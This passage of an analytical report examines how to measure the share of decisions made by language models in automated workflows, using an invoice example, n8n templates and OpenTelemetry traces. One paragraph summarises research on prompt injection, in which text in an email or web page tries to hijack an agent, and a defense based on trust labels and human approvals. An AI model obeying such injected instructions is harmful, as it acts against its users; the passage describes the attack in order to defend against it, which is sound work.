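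*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes programs that branch on a model's yes-or-no answer about whether the screen meets some condition, so the model decides which branch runs. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into programs in which a model answers narrow questions with fixed labels and code combines the labels into a final result. The code makes the final decision, although the model may have answered every question that decision depends on.

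The invoice workflow has the same difficulty. The model extracts the data and chooses the expense category, but each of these decisions leads to only one next step, so neither picks a branch. Rules and a person pick all the branches, so none count as the model's under the branch rule. Yet if the model reads an invoice for 1,200 as 900, the threshold rule correctly finds that 900 is below 1,000, and no person sees the invoice.

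The alternative is to attribute a choice to whatever it depended on, which would make the threshold decision the model's. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the court had to decide whether that covered SCHUFA's score when a lender made the loan decision. It held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of lenders refusing credit in almost every case where the score was too low. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extended the law to companies that only produce a score.

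The ruling is a good reason not to ignore dependence, but its test doesn't transfer well to code. A lender can choose how much weight to give a score, but a line of code follows its inputs every time, so every rule that reads a model's output "draws strongly" on it. In the invoice workflow, the duplicate check uses the extracted invoice number, vendor matching uses the supplier's name, and the final rule depends on whether the matching found a supplier. Only the file type is clearly independent of the model. Under this test, once a model reads the incoming documents, almost every later decision counts as the model's, and replacing all the later model decisions with code wouldn't change the count much.

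A measure of how much the outcome depended on each contributor would be more discriminating. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose one for assigning responsibility when an agent causes harm. A party's causal contribution is

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same run without that party's decisions)

For the misread invoice, replacing the model's reading with the correct amount lowers the chance that the invoice skips approval from 1 to 0, so the model's contribution is 1. If the model had read 1,200 as 1,150, the invoice would have gone to a person either way, and the model's contribution would have been 0.

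But the result depends heavily on what replaces the model's output. If the substitute is the correct amount, a model that reads every invoice perfectly always gets a contribution of zero, so the calculation identifies influential errors but is little help in determining who is deciding. If the substitute is a blank, the workflow stops and the model gets credit for everything. Hu and colleagues call the quantity "a theoretical anchor" and suggest approximating it by replaying runs with parts changed or removed. That seems worth doing after a serious mistake, but far too much work for every invoice.

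The branch rule is much easier to apply because it gives each branch a single maker, and two people reading the same code will usually agree on who that is. However, a small rewrite can change who gets the credit. If the workflow asks the model whether the amount on an invoice exceeds 1,000 and follows the answer, the model gets the credit, but if it asks the model for the amount and makes the comparison in code, the credit goes to a rule. The rewrite is an improvement, since an accountant can now see the amount and change the threshold without editing a prompt, but a misread invoice goes down the wrong branch in either version.

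The best solution is to record one maker for each decision and list the model outputs that the decision used. El Yadouni and Li do something close to this for tool calls. They classify each input as a constant, something the user supplied, a value copied from an earlier result, a value calculated from one, or a choice left to the model. For the approval threshold, the entry would name a rule as the maker and list the extracted amount as the model output it used.

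*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format for such records. Each decision has a type (rule, model, policy check, human or a combination) and links to earlier decisions, each labelled as an input, a constraint, an override or context. Solozobov compared the format with more than 25 existing ones and estimated its overhead from published benchmarks, but did not test it in a working system.

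### Approvals, filters and overrides

When a model proposes an action and a person approves it, there are usually two decisions. For example, a model might choose an expense category from the full list, after which an accountant can only accept or reject it. Crediting only one of them would ignore the other's effect on the result. The approval in the invoice workflow is simpler because the model doesn't recommend whether to pay. It counts provisionally as the person's decision, until someone checks whether the person reads the invoices.

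A rule may also filter a model's answer. For example, code might change the model's category to "other" if the company has never used that category for the supplier. The rule decides the category when it makes this change, and otherwise the model does. The filter counts as an additional decision point only if it can send the invoice somewhere new, such as to an accountant. A check that only makes the model try again is part of the model's decision. If such checks counted separately, an engineer could lower the model share by adding ten format checks that almost never fail.

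The decision-maker can therefore change from one run to the next. Sabouri and colleagues' programs contain 49 model calls for interpreting an input. The programs try a stored answer before each call, and for 37 of the calls that answer was enough. Using a stored answer counts as fixed logic because no model runs. If a model originally supplied the answer, the record should include that too.

If a person overrides a model, the person gets credit for the outcome, but the record needs to include the model's original answer. Otherwise the model share would fall as the model got worse, since people would replace more of its answers. Solozobov's format requires the original output, the replacement, the person's identity and the reason. It also distinguishes an override from a decision assigned to a person from the start. It lists approval as a type of override, but approvals are better counted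 separately because they leave the model's answer in place.

Finally, some decisions need the label "unknown", because a trace may omit the relevant step or an outside company may run the tool and reveal only its answer. El Yadouni and Li face the same problem when they reconstruct what an agent did. If two earlier calls could both have supplied a value, they mark the connection as "suspected" and draw no conclusions from it. If they can't tell what purpose an action served, they keep the action and label it "unknown".

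A count of decisions should include those where it is unknown whether a rule or a model made them. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the known ones, and counting them as rules assumes that no model is involved. In the invoice workflow, vendor matching is labeled "rule" only because someone typed that into the design file. A tool that matches "Smith & Sons Ltd" to "J. Smith and Sons" might use a list of spelling variants or a language model, so "unknown" is the more accurate label until someone checks which.

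### When agents share a decision

All eight invoice decisions have a fixed place in the workflow, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list its decision points beforehand. Nearly every turn also passes the test, because the model could have called a different tool.

When several agents work together, it can be hard to tell where a decision was made, even afterwards. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this decision diffusion. A coordinating agent splits a goal into tasks and gives them to other agents. It then considers their results, may send some tasks out again, and assembles a final answer. That answer comes from many smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and reasoning.

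The decisions in an automated workflow, ordered in time, form a directed acyclic graph, a network in which each decision points to the later ones that used its result and no path leads back to its start. Agents may return to the same question several times, but each round is a new entry in the graph. A record designed for one decision, with one set of inputs and one output, can't represent the whole graph.

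Suppose three agents and a coordinator replace the invoice workflow. One agent reads the invoice, another checks it against the contract and reports that the price is slightly too high, and the coordinator asks a third for the supplier's earlier invoices. Those have the same price, so the coordinator pays. The coordinator made the final choice, but it might have held the invoice if the third agent had fetched invoices from a different year. An auditor couldn't tell from any one log entry who decided to accept the higher price.

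Attributing these choices is easy because a model made all of them, but it is harder to decide how many to count when measuring the model share. Paying the invoice could be one decision or a dozen, and an agent that deliberates for longer adds more model decisions without gaining more authority.

A more stable method is to count each result that the agents hand back to the rest of the workflow and each action they take outside it, such as a payment or an email. Their internal choices can go into a separate total. The main count then stays the same if developers split one agent into three, though anyone investigating a bad payment will still need the internal record.

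Solozobov limits the argument to systems in which agents delegate freely to one another, and accepts that a single agent with a few fixed tools may have only some of these problems. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any real system. It also argues that assigning responsibility is impossible unless the agents share a method of recording what they delegate. That seems too pessimistic for a company that runs all its own agents, since ordinary traces already link each span to its parent, and an investigator can often reconstruct a good deal from those links.

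The argument is stronger when one of the agents belongs to another company. The buyer sees only the request and the answer, and usually can't make the seller disclose what happened in between. The answer may have come from one model decision, fifty, or a lookup table, but the buyer can only count it as one decision by an unknown maker.

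## Computing the share and comparing it over time

In the invoice workflow, a model makes two of the eight decisions in the design, so the model share is 25 percent. The share depends on what the denominator counts, so other correct answers range from 0 to 100 percent.

Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices in a month. None is a duplicate, and every supplier is on file. One hundred invoices are for more than 1,000, so they go to a person, who approves them all. Each invoice goes through seven decisions and those 100 go through an eighth, which makes 7,100 decisions, 2,000 of them by a model. (This accepts the label on the vendor-matching tool. If the tool calls a model, some of the figures below are too low.)

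| Denominator | Formula | Question it answers | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Points assigned to a model ÷ all points in the design | How much of the design relies on a model? | 2 of 8, 25% |
| Decisions executed | Decisions a model made ÷ all decisions made | How much of the daily deciding does a model do? | 2,000 of 7,100, 28.2% |
| Runs | Runs with at least one model decision ÷ all runs | How many cases does a model touch? | 1,000 of 1,000, 100% |
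| Branch choices | Branches a model's answer picked directly ÷ all branches picked | How often does a model directly choose the path? | None, 0% |
| Consequence | Weight of model decisions ÷ weight of all decisions | How much of what is at stake do model decisions carry? | Depends on the weights |

An engineer can calculate the share of decision points before the workflow runs, and it changes only when the design changes. The share of executed decisions also reflects how often each decision comes up. Here it is slightly higher because nine in ten invoices skip the human approval, and for those invoices the model makes two of the seven decisions.

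The share of runs is the measure to use for outage planning. If the provider withdraws the model, every invoice stops, even though the model makes fewer than a third of the decisions. The zero for branch choices means only that the model does not choose the branch itself. If it misreads an amount, the invoice can still go down the wrong path.

The three compiled workflows that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested show a similar gap between measures. Three of their 49 steps, or 6 percent, use a model, but 20 of the 30 test runs, or 67 percent, called one. None of the model's answers picked a branch directly. The 6 percent is a share of steps rather than decisions, so it can't be compared with the invoice workflow's 25 percent.

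Some published percentages can't be compared because of their denominators. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* reports that 48 percent of model outputs steer a program or become something it executes. The calculation excludes decisions made by ordinary code, so a system could score 100 percent with a single model call among thousands of coded branches. The figure also pools 40 very different systems. The researchers found 57 places where the assistant JARVIS calls a model and only two in OpenAI's Codex, so JARVIS had far more influence on the pooled percentage. Among software-engineering agents alone, the figure ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

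### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The first four formulas treat a payment of 20 and a payment of 20,000 alike. To distinguish them, give each decision j a weight w_j, and let m_j be 1 if a model made the decision and 0 otherwise:

weighted share = Σ w_j m_j ÷ Σ w_j

The obvious weight for an invoice decision is the amount of the invoice. Suppose the 900 invoices that skip approval average 300 and the 100 that need it average 5,000. The company then pays 270,000 without approval and 500,000 with it. If each decision is weighted by the full amount of its invoice, the share is 26.1 percent. This is close to the unweighted 28.2 percent because the model makes the same two decisions on large and small invoices.

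It is more useful to measure how much money is paid without a person's approval. Of the 770,000 that the company paid, 270,000, or 35 percent, was paid without approval, using data that a model had extracted. If the company raised the threshold so far that no invoice needed approval, the share of money paid without approval would rise from 35 to 100 percent. The model share of executed decisions would rise only from 28.2 to 28.6 percent, which anyone tracking that share alone would probably take for noise.

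The 35 percent is not an estimate of losses, because the model presumably read most of those invoices correctly. The model also extracted the data for the payments in the other 65 percent.

Many workflows have no natural unit like money, so someone has to score the consequences. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes an impact score from 1 to 10 for the worst harm a wrong output could cause. Looking up information with no further action scores 1, a recommendation to a person with real authority scores 5, and direct access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line sets the score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, which is sensible because the people who own a workflow have an incentive to understate its risk.

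Scores like these were designed to rate agents, so using them to weight individual decisions needs care. Suppose the company gives 8 to extraction, vendor matching, approval and payment, 5 to the duplicate check and the threshold, 2 to the expense category and 1 to the file type. The weighted share of executed decisions is then 26.5 percent. If a colleague gives extraction a 4 instead, the share drops to 17.8 percent. The formula also treats an 8 as four times as serious as a 2, which nobody has established. Because the top score already reflects the absence of human confirmation, a separate adjustment for human approval would count the same safeguard twice.

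### Ratios that count people

Other published ratios look like the reverse of a model share because they measure how often a person has to step in. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI systems for chemistry, suggest reporting

human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary workflow can't continue without it. Monitoring, inspecting results afterwards, setting the initial limits and having an emergency stop don't count. Checking a protocol before the instruments run counts if the system has to wait for the check. AutoLabs, which writes laboratory protocols, has such a gate, so Li and colleagues rank it below systems that carry out experiments on their own.

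In the invoice workflow, approval is a mandatory gate for any invoice over 1,000. The rate is 1.4 percent if all 7,100 decisions are consequential and 10 percent if only the final decision to pay is. Li and colleagues give examples of consequential decisions, such as choosing a candidate molecule or deciding when to stop, but anyone applying the formula elsewhere would have to publish a list of the decisions they count as consequential.

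Subtracting the human-intervention rate from 100 percent gives the combined share of decisions made by models and code, not the model share alone. If the company replaced every rule in the invoice workflow with a model call, the model share would rise from 28.2 to 98.6 percent, but the human-intervention rate would stay at 1.4 percent.

The same interventions can also produce two rates. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists one formula that averages interventions over runs and another that divides them by steps. For the invoices, the first gives 10 percent and the second gives 1.4 percent if each decision is a step. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) combines a rate of consultation with a rate of self-generated tasks into one autonomy score for supply-chain agents.

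*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a count instead of a rate. The paper studies agents that have to resist prompt injection, in which text in an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. A common defense is to ask a person before every consequential action. The paper examines an alternative that labels all data as trusted or untrusted and tracks which data could have influenced each action. Actions that comply with a fixed policy go ahead, and a person has to approve the rest.

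Their measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes successfully. No people took part in the tests. The researchers counted the actions that would have required approval and assumed a person would have approved each one.

With OpenAI's o3-mini on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, an agent that asked about every consequential action had a load of 48.2, averaged over five repeats. Adding labels and policy checks to the same agent reduced the load to 32.4, and the agent completed just as many tasks. An existing design that also hides untrusted text from the planning model had a load of 18.8.

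When human approvals fell from 48.2 to 32.4, the model presumably chose about as many actions as before, while code took over some of the approvals. Suppose a model chooses 48 actions and a person approves each one, so the model makes 48 of 96 decisions, or 50 percent. With the policy checks, the model still chooses 48 actions, code makes 48 checks and a person gives 32 approvals, so the model makes 48 of 128 decisions, or 37.5 percent. The model's share has fallen, but so has human oversight. The change may still be worthwhile, since the policy can stop an injection that a tired person would approve, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against a model that misunderstands the task.

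A total such as 48.2 also needs context that a ratio would partly supply. The total would double if the researchers ran twice as many similar tasks, and an agent could have a lower load just because it completed fewer tasks. The second problem is small in their results. When run with o4-mini, the researchers' agent, Prudentia, had a load of 19.2, against 36.8 for the existing design, a reduction of 48 percent. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent against 75.7, but its load per completed task was still 46 percent lower.

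More confusingly, the paper uses the same name for averages in a second test, on simulated websites, where the simple agent's load is between 1 and 4. Those figures aren't directly comparable with 48.2, which is a total.

The number of approvals also depends on how much each one covers. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten items to carry out. An agent can ask for approval ten times, or ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do all ten. The second approach reduces the load from ten to one, but the person authorizes the same ten actions either way. Their other measure, the proportion of tasks completed with at most k approvals, is easier to compare between test sets because it has a denominator. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, the simple agent completed 24.3 percent of tasks and Prudentia completed 59.1 percent.

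### Change within workflows and change in their mix

A company with many workflows will usually want one figure for all of them, but that figure can fall even when nobody has changed any workflow. Suppose workflows A and B each make 5,000 decisions a month, with model shares of 10 percent and 50 percent. If A grows to 15,000 decisions a month and both shares stay the same, the combined share falls from 30 percent to 20 percent.

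| Workflow | Decisions before | By a model | Decisions after | By a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| B, 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) |

Although the model makes a third more decisions, the total share falls by ten percentage points, solely because the workflow with less model judgment now handles more of the work.

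To separate this effect from real changes to the workflows, write the total share as an average:

S = Σ v_i s_i

Here s_i is the model share of workflow i, and v_i is that workflow's fraction of all the decisions the company counts. The change in S between two periods then splits exactly into two parts:

change in S = Σ (average v_i × change in s_i) + Σ (average s_i × change in v_i)

The first sum is the change within workflows, and the second is the change in their mix. "Average" means the mean of the earlier and later values. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

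In the example, neither workflow's share changed, so the first sum is zero. A's fraction of decisions rose from 50 to 75 percent and B's fell from 50 to 25 percent. The second sum is therefore 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.50 × 0.25 = −0.10, which is the entire fall in the overall share.

If engineers also convert some of B's decisions to code, reducing its share from 50 to 40 percent, the total falls further, to 17.5 percent. B's average fraction of decisions is 37.5 percent, so the change within workflows is 0.375 × −0.10, or −3.75 points. The change in mix accounts for the other −8.75 points. The engineers' work therefore explains less than a third of the 12.5-point fall, although a company might otherwise attribute all of it to them.

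Averaging B's earlier and later fractions of decisions is a convention. Using only the earlier fraction would credit the engineers with 5 points, and using only the later one would credit them with 2.5. Neither is wrong, but a company that switches between them from one quarter to the next can make its progress look faster or slower.

New workflows need a separate term because they have no earlier share. The simplest approach is to calculate the change for workflows that existed in both periods, then add

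n × (share in new workflows − share in continuing workflows)

where n is the new workflows' fraction of all decisions in the later period. Suppose the company in the first example also introduces a coding agent that makes 10,000 decisions, 95 percent of them by a model. The agent makes a third of all decisions, so it adds ⅓ × (95 − 20), or 25 points, and the total goes from 20 to 45 percent. A company could truthfully report a fall of ten points in its established workflows or a rise of 15 points overall.

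Malik recommends using the ratio of deterministic, hybrid and agent-led runs to measure a platform's maturity. At Microsoft, the share of runs that use a model fell by 45 points. Some of that fall must come from workflows that were converted to run without a model, because every run used one at the start. How much of it does so depends on which incidents became more common as the total doubled.

If every kind of incident doubled, the whole fall came from conversion. At the other extreme, if only one kind of incident stopped using a model and it grew from 10 percent of all incidents to 45 percent, conversion would account for 27.5 points and the change in mix for 17.5. Malik gives no breakdown by kind of incident, so outsiders can't tell where the actual split falls between these cases. Cost fell either way, but a platform doesn't mature by receiving more of its easiest incidents.

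### Adding coded steps to the denominator

The share within a single workflow can also fall when the model's work hasn't changed. Suppose engineers add four coded checks to the invoice workflow: whether the workflow accepts the currency, whether the date is in the future, whether the total is positive and whether the invoice has a purchase-order number. Each check can put an invoice on hold, so each is a decision point. The model still makes two decisions on every invoice, but its share falls from 25 to 16.7 percent of decision points and from 28.2 to 18.0 percent of executed decisions.

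This can happen without anyone gaming the figure, because checks accumulate in most software, and some of them are valuable. A rule that compares the total with the sum of the individual items lowers the share by the same amount as a rule that rejects negative totals, even though the first would catch many misread amounts and the second might never be triggered.

Loops have a much larger effect. The longest run García-Carrasco and colleagues observed took 130 steps, although none of their three main workflows has more than 20 in its design. In one recompiled version of their song workflow, a model interprets the comparison in the request, such as "before 2021", and code then checks each song against it. If the model makes one decision and the code makes one per song, the model share is 9 percent for a user with ten songs and 0.1 percent for a user with a thousand, but one misinterpretation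 could delete hundreds of songs from the larger library.

One remedy is to count each decision point at most once per run, so that the share doesn't depend on how many items the loop covers, such as songs in a music library. This loses information when the model judges each item separately, as when it reads 50 job applications in one run. The count should therefore be one decision if a single answer applies to every item, and 50 if each application gets its own answer.

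Publishing the number of model decisions per run next to the share also helps. In the invoice example, this number is two both before and after the extra checks, which shows that the model's role hasn't shrunk. When comparing two periods, a company can also calculate the later share using only the decision points that existed in the earlier period, and list the new ones separately. That figure will still fall if code takes over one of those decisions from the model.

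### How much of a change could be chance

If the company has traced every invoice, 28.2 percent is exact for that month. The figure is uncertain if the company examines only a sample of runs, or uses one month to estimate how the workflow usually behaves.

Decisions in the same run tend to be handled the same way, because an unusual case may send the whole run to an agent while a familiar one goes entirely to code. It is therefore a mistake to treat the 7,100 decisions as independent observations. Suppose an auditor samples 100 runs of 20 decisions each. An agent makes every decision in 50 runs, and code makes every decision in the other 50. Treating the 2,000 decisions as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 52 percent for the model share, while treating each run as one observation gives about 40 to 60 percent.

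The usual way to get the wider interval is to resample whole runs, a method that statisticians call a cluster bootstrap:

1. From the 100 runs, draw 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Add up the model decisions in the drawn runs and divide by all the decisions in them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

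To compare two months, the analyst resamples each month separately and calculates the difference each time. The same procedure works for splitting that difference into change within workflows and change in their mix.

Resampling whole runs can narrow the interval rather than widen it. Every invoice involves two model decisions out of seven or eight, so the share barely varies from sample to sample. The interval is about 28.1 to 28.2 percent, whereas treating the decisions as independent would give 27.1 to 29.2 percent.

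Sometimes even runs are not independent. When one network failure triggers 50 nearly identical incidents, it makes more sense to resample failures or days than individual runs.

Small samples are a particular problem for workflows that seldom use a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which discusses when to give an agent more authority, notes that nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 give the same rate with very different precision. By a standard method, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 60 to 98 percent and 83 to 94 percent. García-Carrasco and colleagues make a similar point about their 30 successes in 30 runs, which are consistent with a true success rate as low as 90 percent. Likewise, an auditor who finds no model call in 30 randomly chosen runs can't rule out that one run in ten contains one.

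*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends first identifying the smallest change that would alter a decision, then collecting enough cases to detect it. The same applies to a model share. If a company would act only on a change of ten percentage points, it doesn't need a sample large enough to detect a change of one.

Resampling cannot detect labeling errors. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, language-model agents did the initial analysis, and two researchers then checked it independently. They disagreed on 604 of 17,428 judgments, which a third researcher settled. That rate is low, but the researchers had first agreed on detailed guidelines and tested them on six systems. Two engineers labeling a workflow from scratch would probably disagree more often, and they should report their disagreement rate.

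### What to state with the figure

Readers need the counts behind a percentage more than the percentage itself, because they can use the counts to recalculate the share under a different convention. Tunguz published no counts, and Malik published no breakdown by workflow, so nobody else could repeat either calculation a year later and tell whether the share had actually changed.

For the invoice workflow, a complete entry could look like this:

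| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Invoice payments only, design unchanged during the month |
| Period and coverage | One month, 1,000 invoices, all traced |
| Denominator | Decisions executed |
| Counting rules | One decision per decision point per invoice, retries and format checks excluded |
| Attribution rule | Credit whatever produced the outcome, and list any model outputs it used |
| Counts | Model 2,000, rules 4,000, people 100, unknown 1,000 (vendor matching) |
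| Model share | At least 28.2% |
| Model decisions per run | At least 2 |
| Consequence | 270,000 of 770,000 paid on model-extracted data without human approval |
| Labeling | Two engineers working separately, with the number of disagreements |
| Uncertainty | No sampling error for this month, whole invoices resampled for comparisons |
| Change since the last count | Points due to changes within workflows, their mix and new workflows, plus any decision points added or removed |

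## Taking the count from workflow files and run traces

The counts in that entry can come from the workflow's design file, which lists its steps and the connections between them, or from traces of its runs. Design files are easier to collect, and researchers can compare thousands of them at once. But a design file shows only what a workflow could do, so measuring the share of executed decisions requires traces. Ordinary traces leave out most of the information needed for the count.

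### A count of 6,003 workflow files

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyzes 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where people build workflows by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a screen. n8n stores each workflow as a structured text file that lists the nodes, their settings and their connections. The researchers kept only workflows with at least one model component, so their figures don't show how common models are on n8n. They wanted to know how often a model's output can reach the outside world and what it must pass through first.

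Their software first labeled each node as one of four kinds: a step involving a model, an outside action such as sending an email or a chat message, workflow logic such as a branch, parser or validation check, or human control. They set a stricter test for human control. A word such as "review" in a node's name wasn't enough, because it might describe the task, as in summarizing product reviews. The node had to be of an approval type or contain an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval".

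The software then followed the connections forward from each model node for up to six steps, looking for an outside action. If it found one, it recorded whether workflow logic or a person came in between. Each workflow got a single label. It was labeled human-gated if any path had a human gate, and logic-gated if none did but at least one path went through workflow logic. A direct path from model to action determined the label only when the workflow had neither kind of gated path.

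| What the search found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A path through workflow logic, none through a person | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Only direct paths from a model to an outside action | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A model, but no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model that the search could start from | 372 | 6.2% |
| At least one path through a human gate | 167 | 2.8% |

The software found a route from a model to an outside action in 4,268 workflows, and about 4 percent of those workflows have a human gate.

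These figures describe where a model's output can go. They don't measure model share, because most nodes involve no decision. Calculating a static model share from the same files would require applying the decision-point test to every node. A node that branches on a condition would pass, but one that merges two lists or renames a field usually wouldn't.

"Logic-gated" also sounds more reassuring than it should. A parser that extracts the model's answer from the surrounding text counts as workflow logic, even if it passes on every well-formed answer. One template that Tang and colleagues examined in detail processes invoices uploaded to Slack, a workplace chat service. A model reads the fields, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. None of these steps checks the fields against the original invoice, as the researchers point out, so an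 amount the model misread can pass through all of them.

### How the labeling rules shape the figures

The six-step limit keeps the software from connecting a model to a distant, unrelated action in a large workflow, but it can also make the software miss real connections. In the Slack invoice template, a person decides ambiguous cases. The researchers describe five or six nodes between the model and the message requesting that decision, so the human gate is at about the limit of the search. A more careful author might add one or two checks, and the workflow could then lose its human-gated label.

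The priority rule, by contrast, raises the human figure. A workflow that drafts a public post for a manager to approve counts as human-gated even if it also sends ten kinds of automatic email that nobody sees first. The 2.8 percent is therefore the share of workflows with at least one human gate. The share in which a person approves every outside action can only be lower, apart from any gates the software missed. The rule also means that 26.5 percent understates how common direct paths are, because a workflow with nine direct paths and one through a parser counts as logic-gated.

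The software may have missed some human gates. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and report that it had captured the paths correctly, but a random sample of that size would contain only five or six human-gated workflows. Even if the check found no missed gates among the other 194 or so, the true rate of missed gates could still be about 1.5 percent. That would add some 90 human-gated workflows to the 167 already counted and raise their share to a little over 4 percent, so human gates would still be rare.

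Some human control doesn't appear in the workflow file. The paper's introductory example sorts incoming email and writes replies, which it saves as drafts in Gmail. A person still has to press "send", but that happens in Gmail after the workflow has finished. Tang and colleagues label both saving a draft and sending an email as outside actions, though they acknowledge that the two are very different.

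The labeling can also miss model calls. n8n has a generic node for contacting any web address, and the researchers treated it as a model call only if its settings pointed to a known model service, such as OpenAI's. If a company routes its model calls through its own server, the node looks like an ordinary web request. The labeling then misses a model decision, and may also count it as an "outside action" that another model appears to trigger. The rule is sensible, since treating every web request as a possible model call would be worse, but it makes the count of models in the files a minimum.

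Tools attached to an agent are probably a bigger problem. In n8n, a developer can attach tools to an agent node, and the model chooses which to use during the run. Tang and colleagues put these attachments in a separate graph from the ordinary connections, and their search for outside actions appears to follow only the ordinary ones. If so, an agent that can choose to send email but has no node after it gets the label "low autonomy". The templates contain 3,435 tool-to-agent attachments, so this could affect many workflows.

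Even the number of workflows with a model depends on the counting rule. In one part of the study, 5,022 of the 6,003 files have a model in the ordinary flow of execution. In the part about outside actions, the software found a model in 5,631 of the same files. The first count is lower because it leaves out components that only configure other nodes.

Labeling errors matter a good deal for anyone who wants to quote 2.8 percent as the rate of human oversight in automated work, but less for a company counting its own workflows, because its engineers can open the 20 files that look odd and correct the labels. The templates are also public examples, many written as tutorials, and a company's private version may have an approval step that the tutorial left out.

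### Why a file can't give the share of executed decisions

A design file lists the branches but doesn't record how often runs take them. Suppose a rule sends each customer request to either a coded handler or a model, and whichever receives it makes one decision. The design has three decision points (the rule, the handler and the model), so its model share is 33 percent. In actual runs, the model makes 5 percent of the decisions if nine in ten requests go to the handler, and 45 percent if nine in ten go to the model.

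Tang and colleagues make the same point about failures. A file can show that the author added a fallback branch, but not whether any real input has ever triggered it. An agent's decisions are even harder to count from the file, because the agent is a single node there but may make two decisions in one run and thirty in the next.

The workflow file is the best place to start because it lists every decision point, including those the traced runs never reached. Traces can then show how often runs reach each one. But the file and the traces have to use the same name for each decision, which ordinary traces don't guarantee.

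### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that specify what to call each kind of span and which fields to attach. If different tools follow them, an engineer can search the traces of several systems with one query. The conventions for generative AI cover most of what an agent does:

| Span | What it records | What a count of decisions still needs |
|---|---|---|
| `chat`, `generate_content` or `text_completion` | One request to a model | Whether the answer settled anything |
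| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Who chose the tool, and whether a model runs inside it |
| `invoke_agent` | A whole agent run | How many of the agent's choices to count |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents or other AI operations | Which branches the code picked |

The span names `invoke_agent` and `invoke_workflow` don't reliably separate agents from workflows. OpenTelemetry's guidance is to use `invoke_workflow` only if the software can reliably determine that it is running a workflow. CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents, has a separate concept for the team, so it should use the workflow span. Google's toolkit, ADK, treats a workflow as another kind of agent, so the same process appears there as `invoke_agent`. A count of workflow spans across a company may therefore reflect which toolkits its developers prefer.

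More seriously, these conventions apply only to operations that involve generative AI. When engineers remove the last model call from a workflow, it may stop producing any of these spans and disappear from a dashboard built on them. The workflows left on the dashboard are those that still use models, so the measured share can stay high, or even rise, as the company removes models from more workflows. Such a count would miss Malik's 45 percent of runs without a model. The denominator has to come from a list of all runs, whether or not they produce these spans.

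The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of August 21, the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Before the move, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, according to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of data. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and version 1.41 added the workflow span and required each tool span's name to include the tool's name.

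Changes like these can produce a false trend. If a query finds model calls by the old provider field, it will miss calls from any service that has upgraded, and the model share will seem to fall. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software to keep the old version as the default and let users opt in to the new one. This prevents sudden breaks, but two services in one company may use different names for years. Anyone comparing two periods should check that the query finds known model calls from both.

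Coverage also varies by toolkit, because someone has to write the code that produces the spans for each one. A missing model span may therefore mean only that nobody has written the code to record the model call. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes writing this code as substantial engineering work and tests whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

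### Two proposals for recording decisions

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields as they stood when they moved to a new repository. They cover the model requested, the model that answered, the tool's name and inputs, and the number of tokens, but none identifies who made a decision or records that a person approved something. Wang's description of the new repository adds operations for planning and memory, but nothing that identifies the decision-maker or records approval.

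The closest fields are those for evaluations, which hold a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A team could store a manager's approval there, but the fields are meant for judgments of a model's response, and the evaluator is often another model. Someone reading the trace later could not tell from a "pass" whether a manager had approved the payment or a model had graded it.

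In May 2025, a developer tried to add information closer to what is needed for a count. Pull request 2247, *feat(gen-ai): add agent.node attributes for agent-graph spans* (nadeemc2, 2025), would give each step of an agent's run an identifier, a link to the step above it, and one of four types: model call, tool call, decision or vector search (a lookup by similarity of meaning).

One reviewer asked how the types would map onto existing toolkits and wasn't sure that "node" was a good concept. Another objected that no span in the conventions would use the new fields, and that a span for each step would only duplicate the model or tool span beneath it. The proposal was marked "Blocked" in OpenTelemetry's tracker four days after it was opened. It was still open in September 2025, and its fields do not appear in the list.

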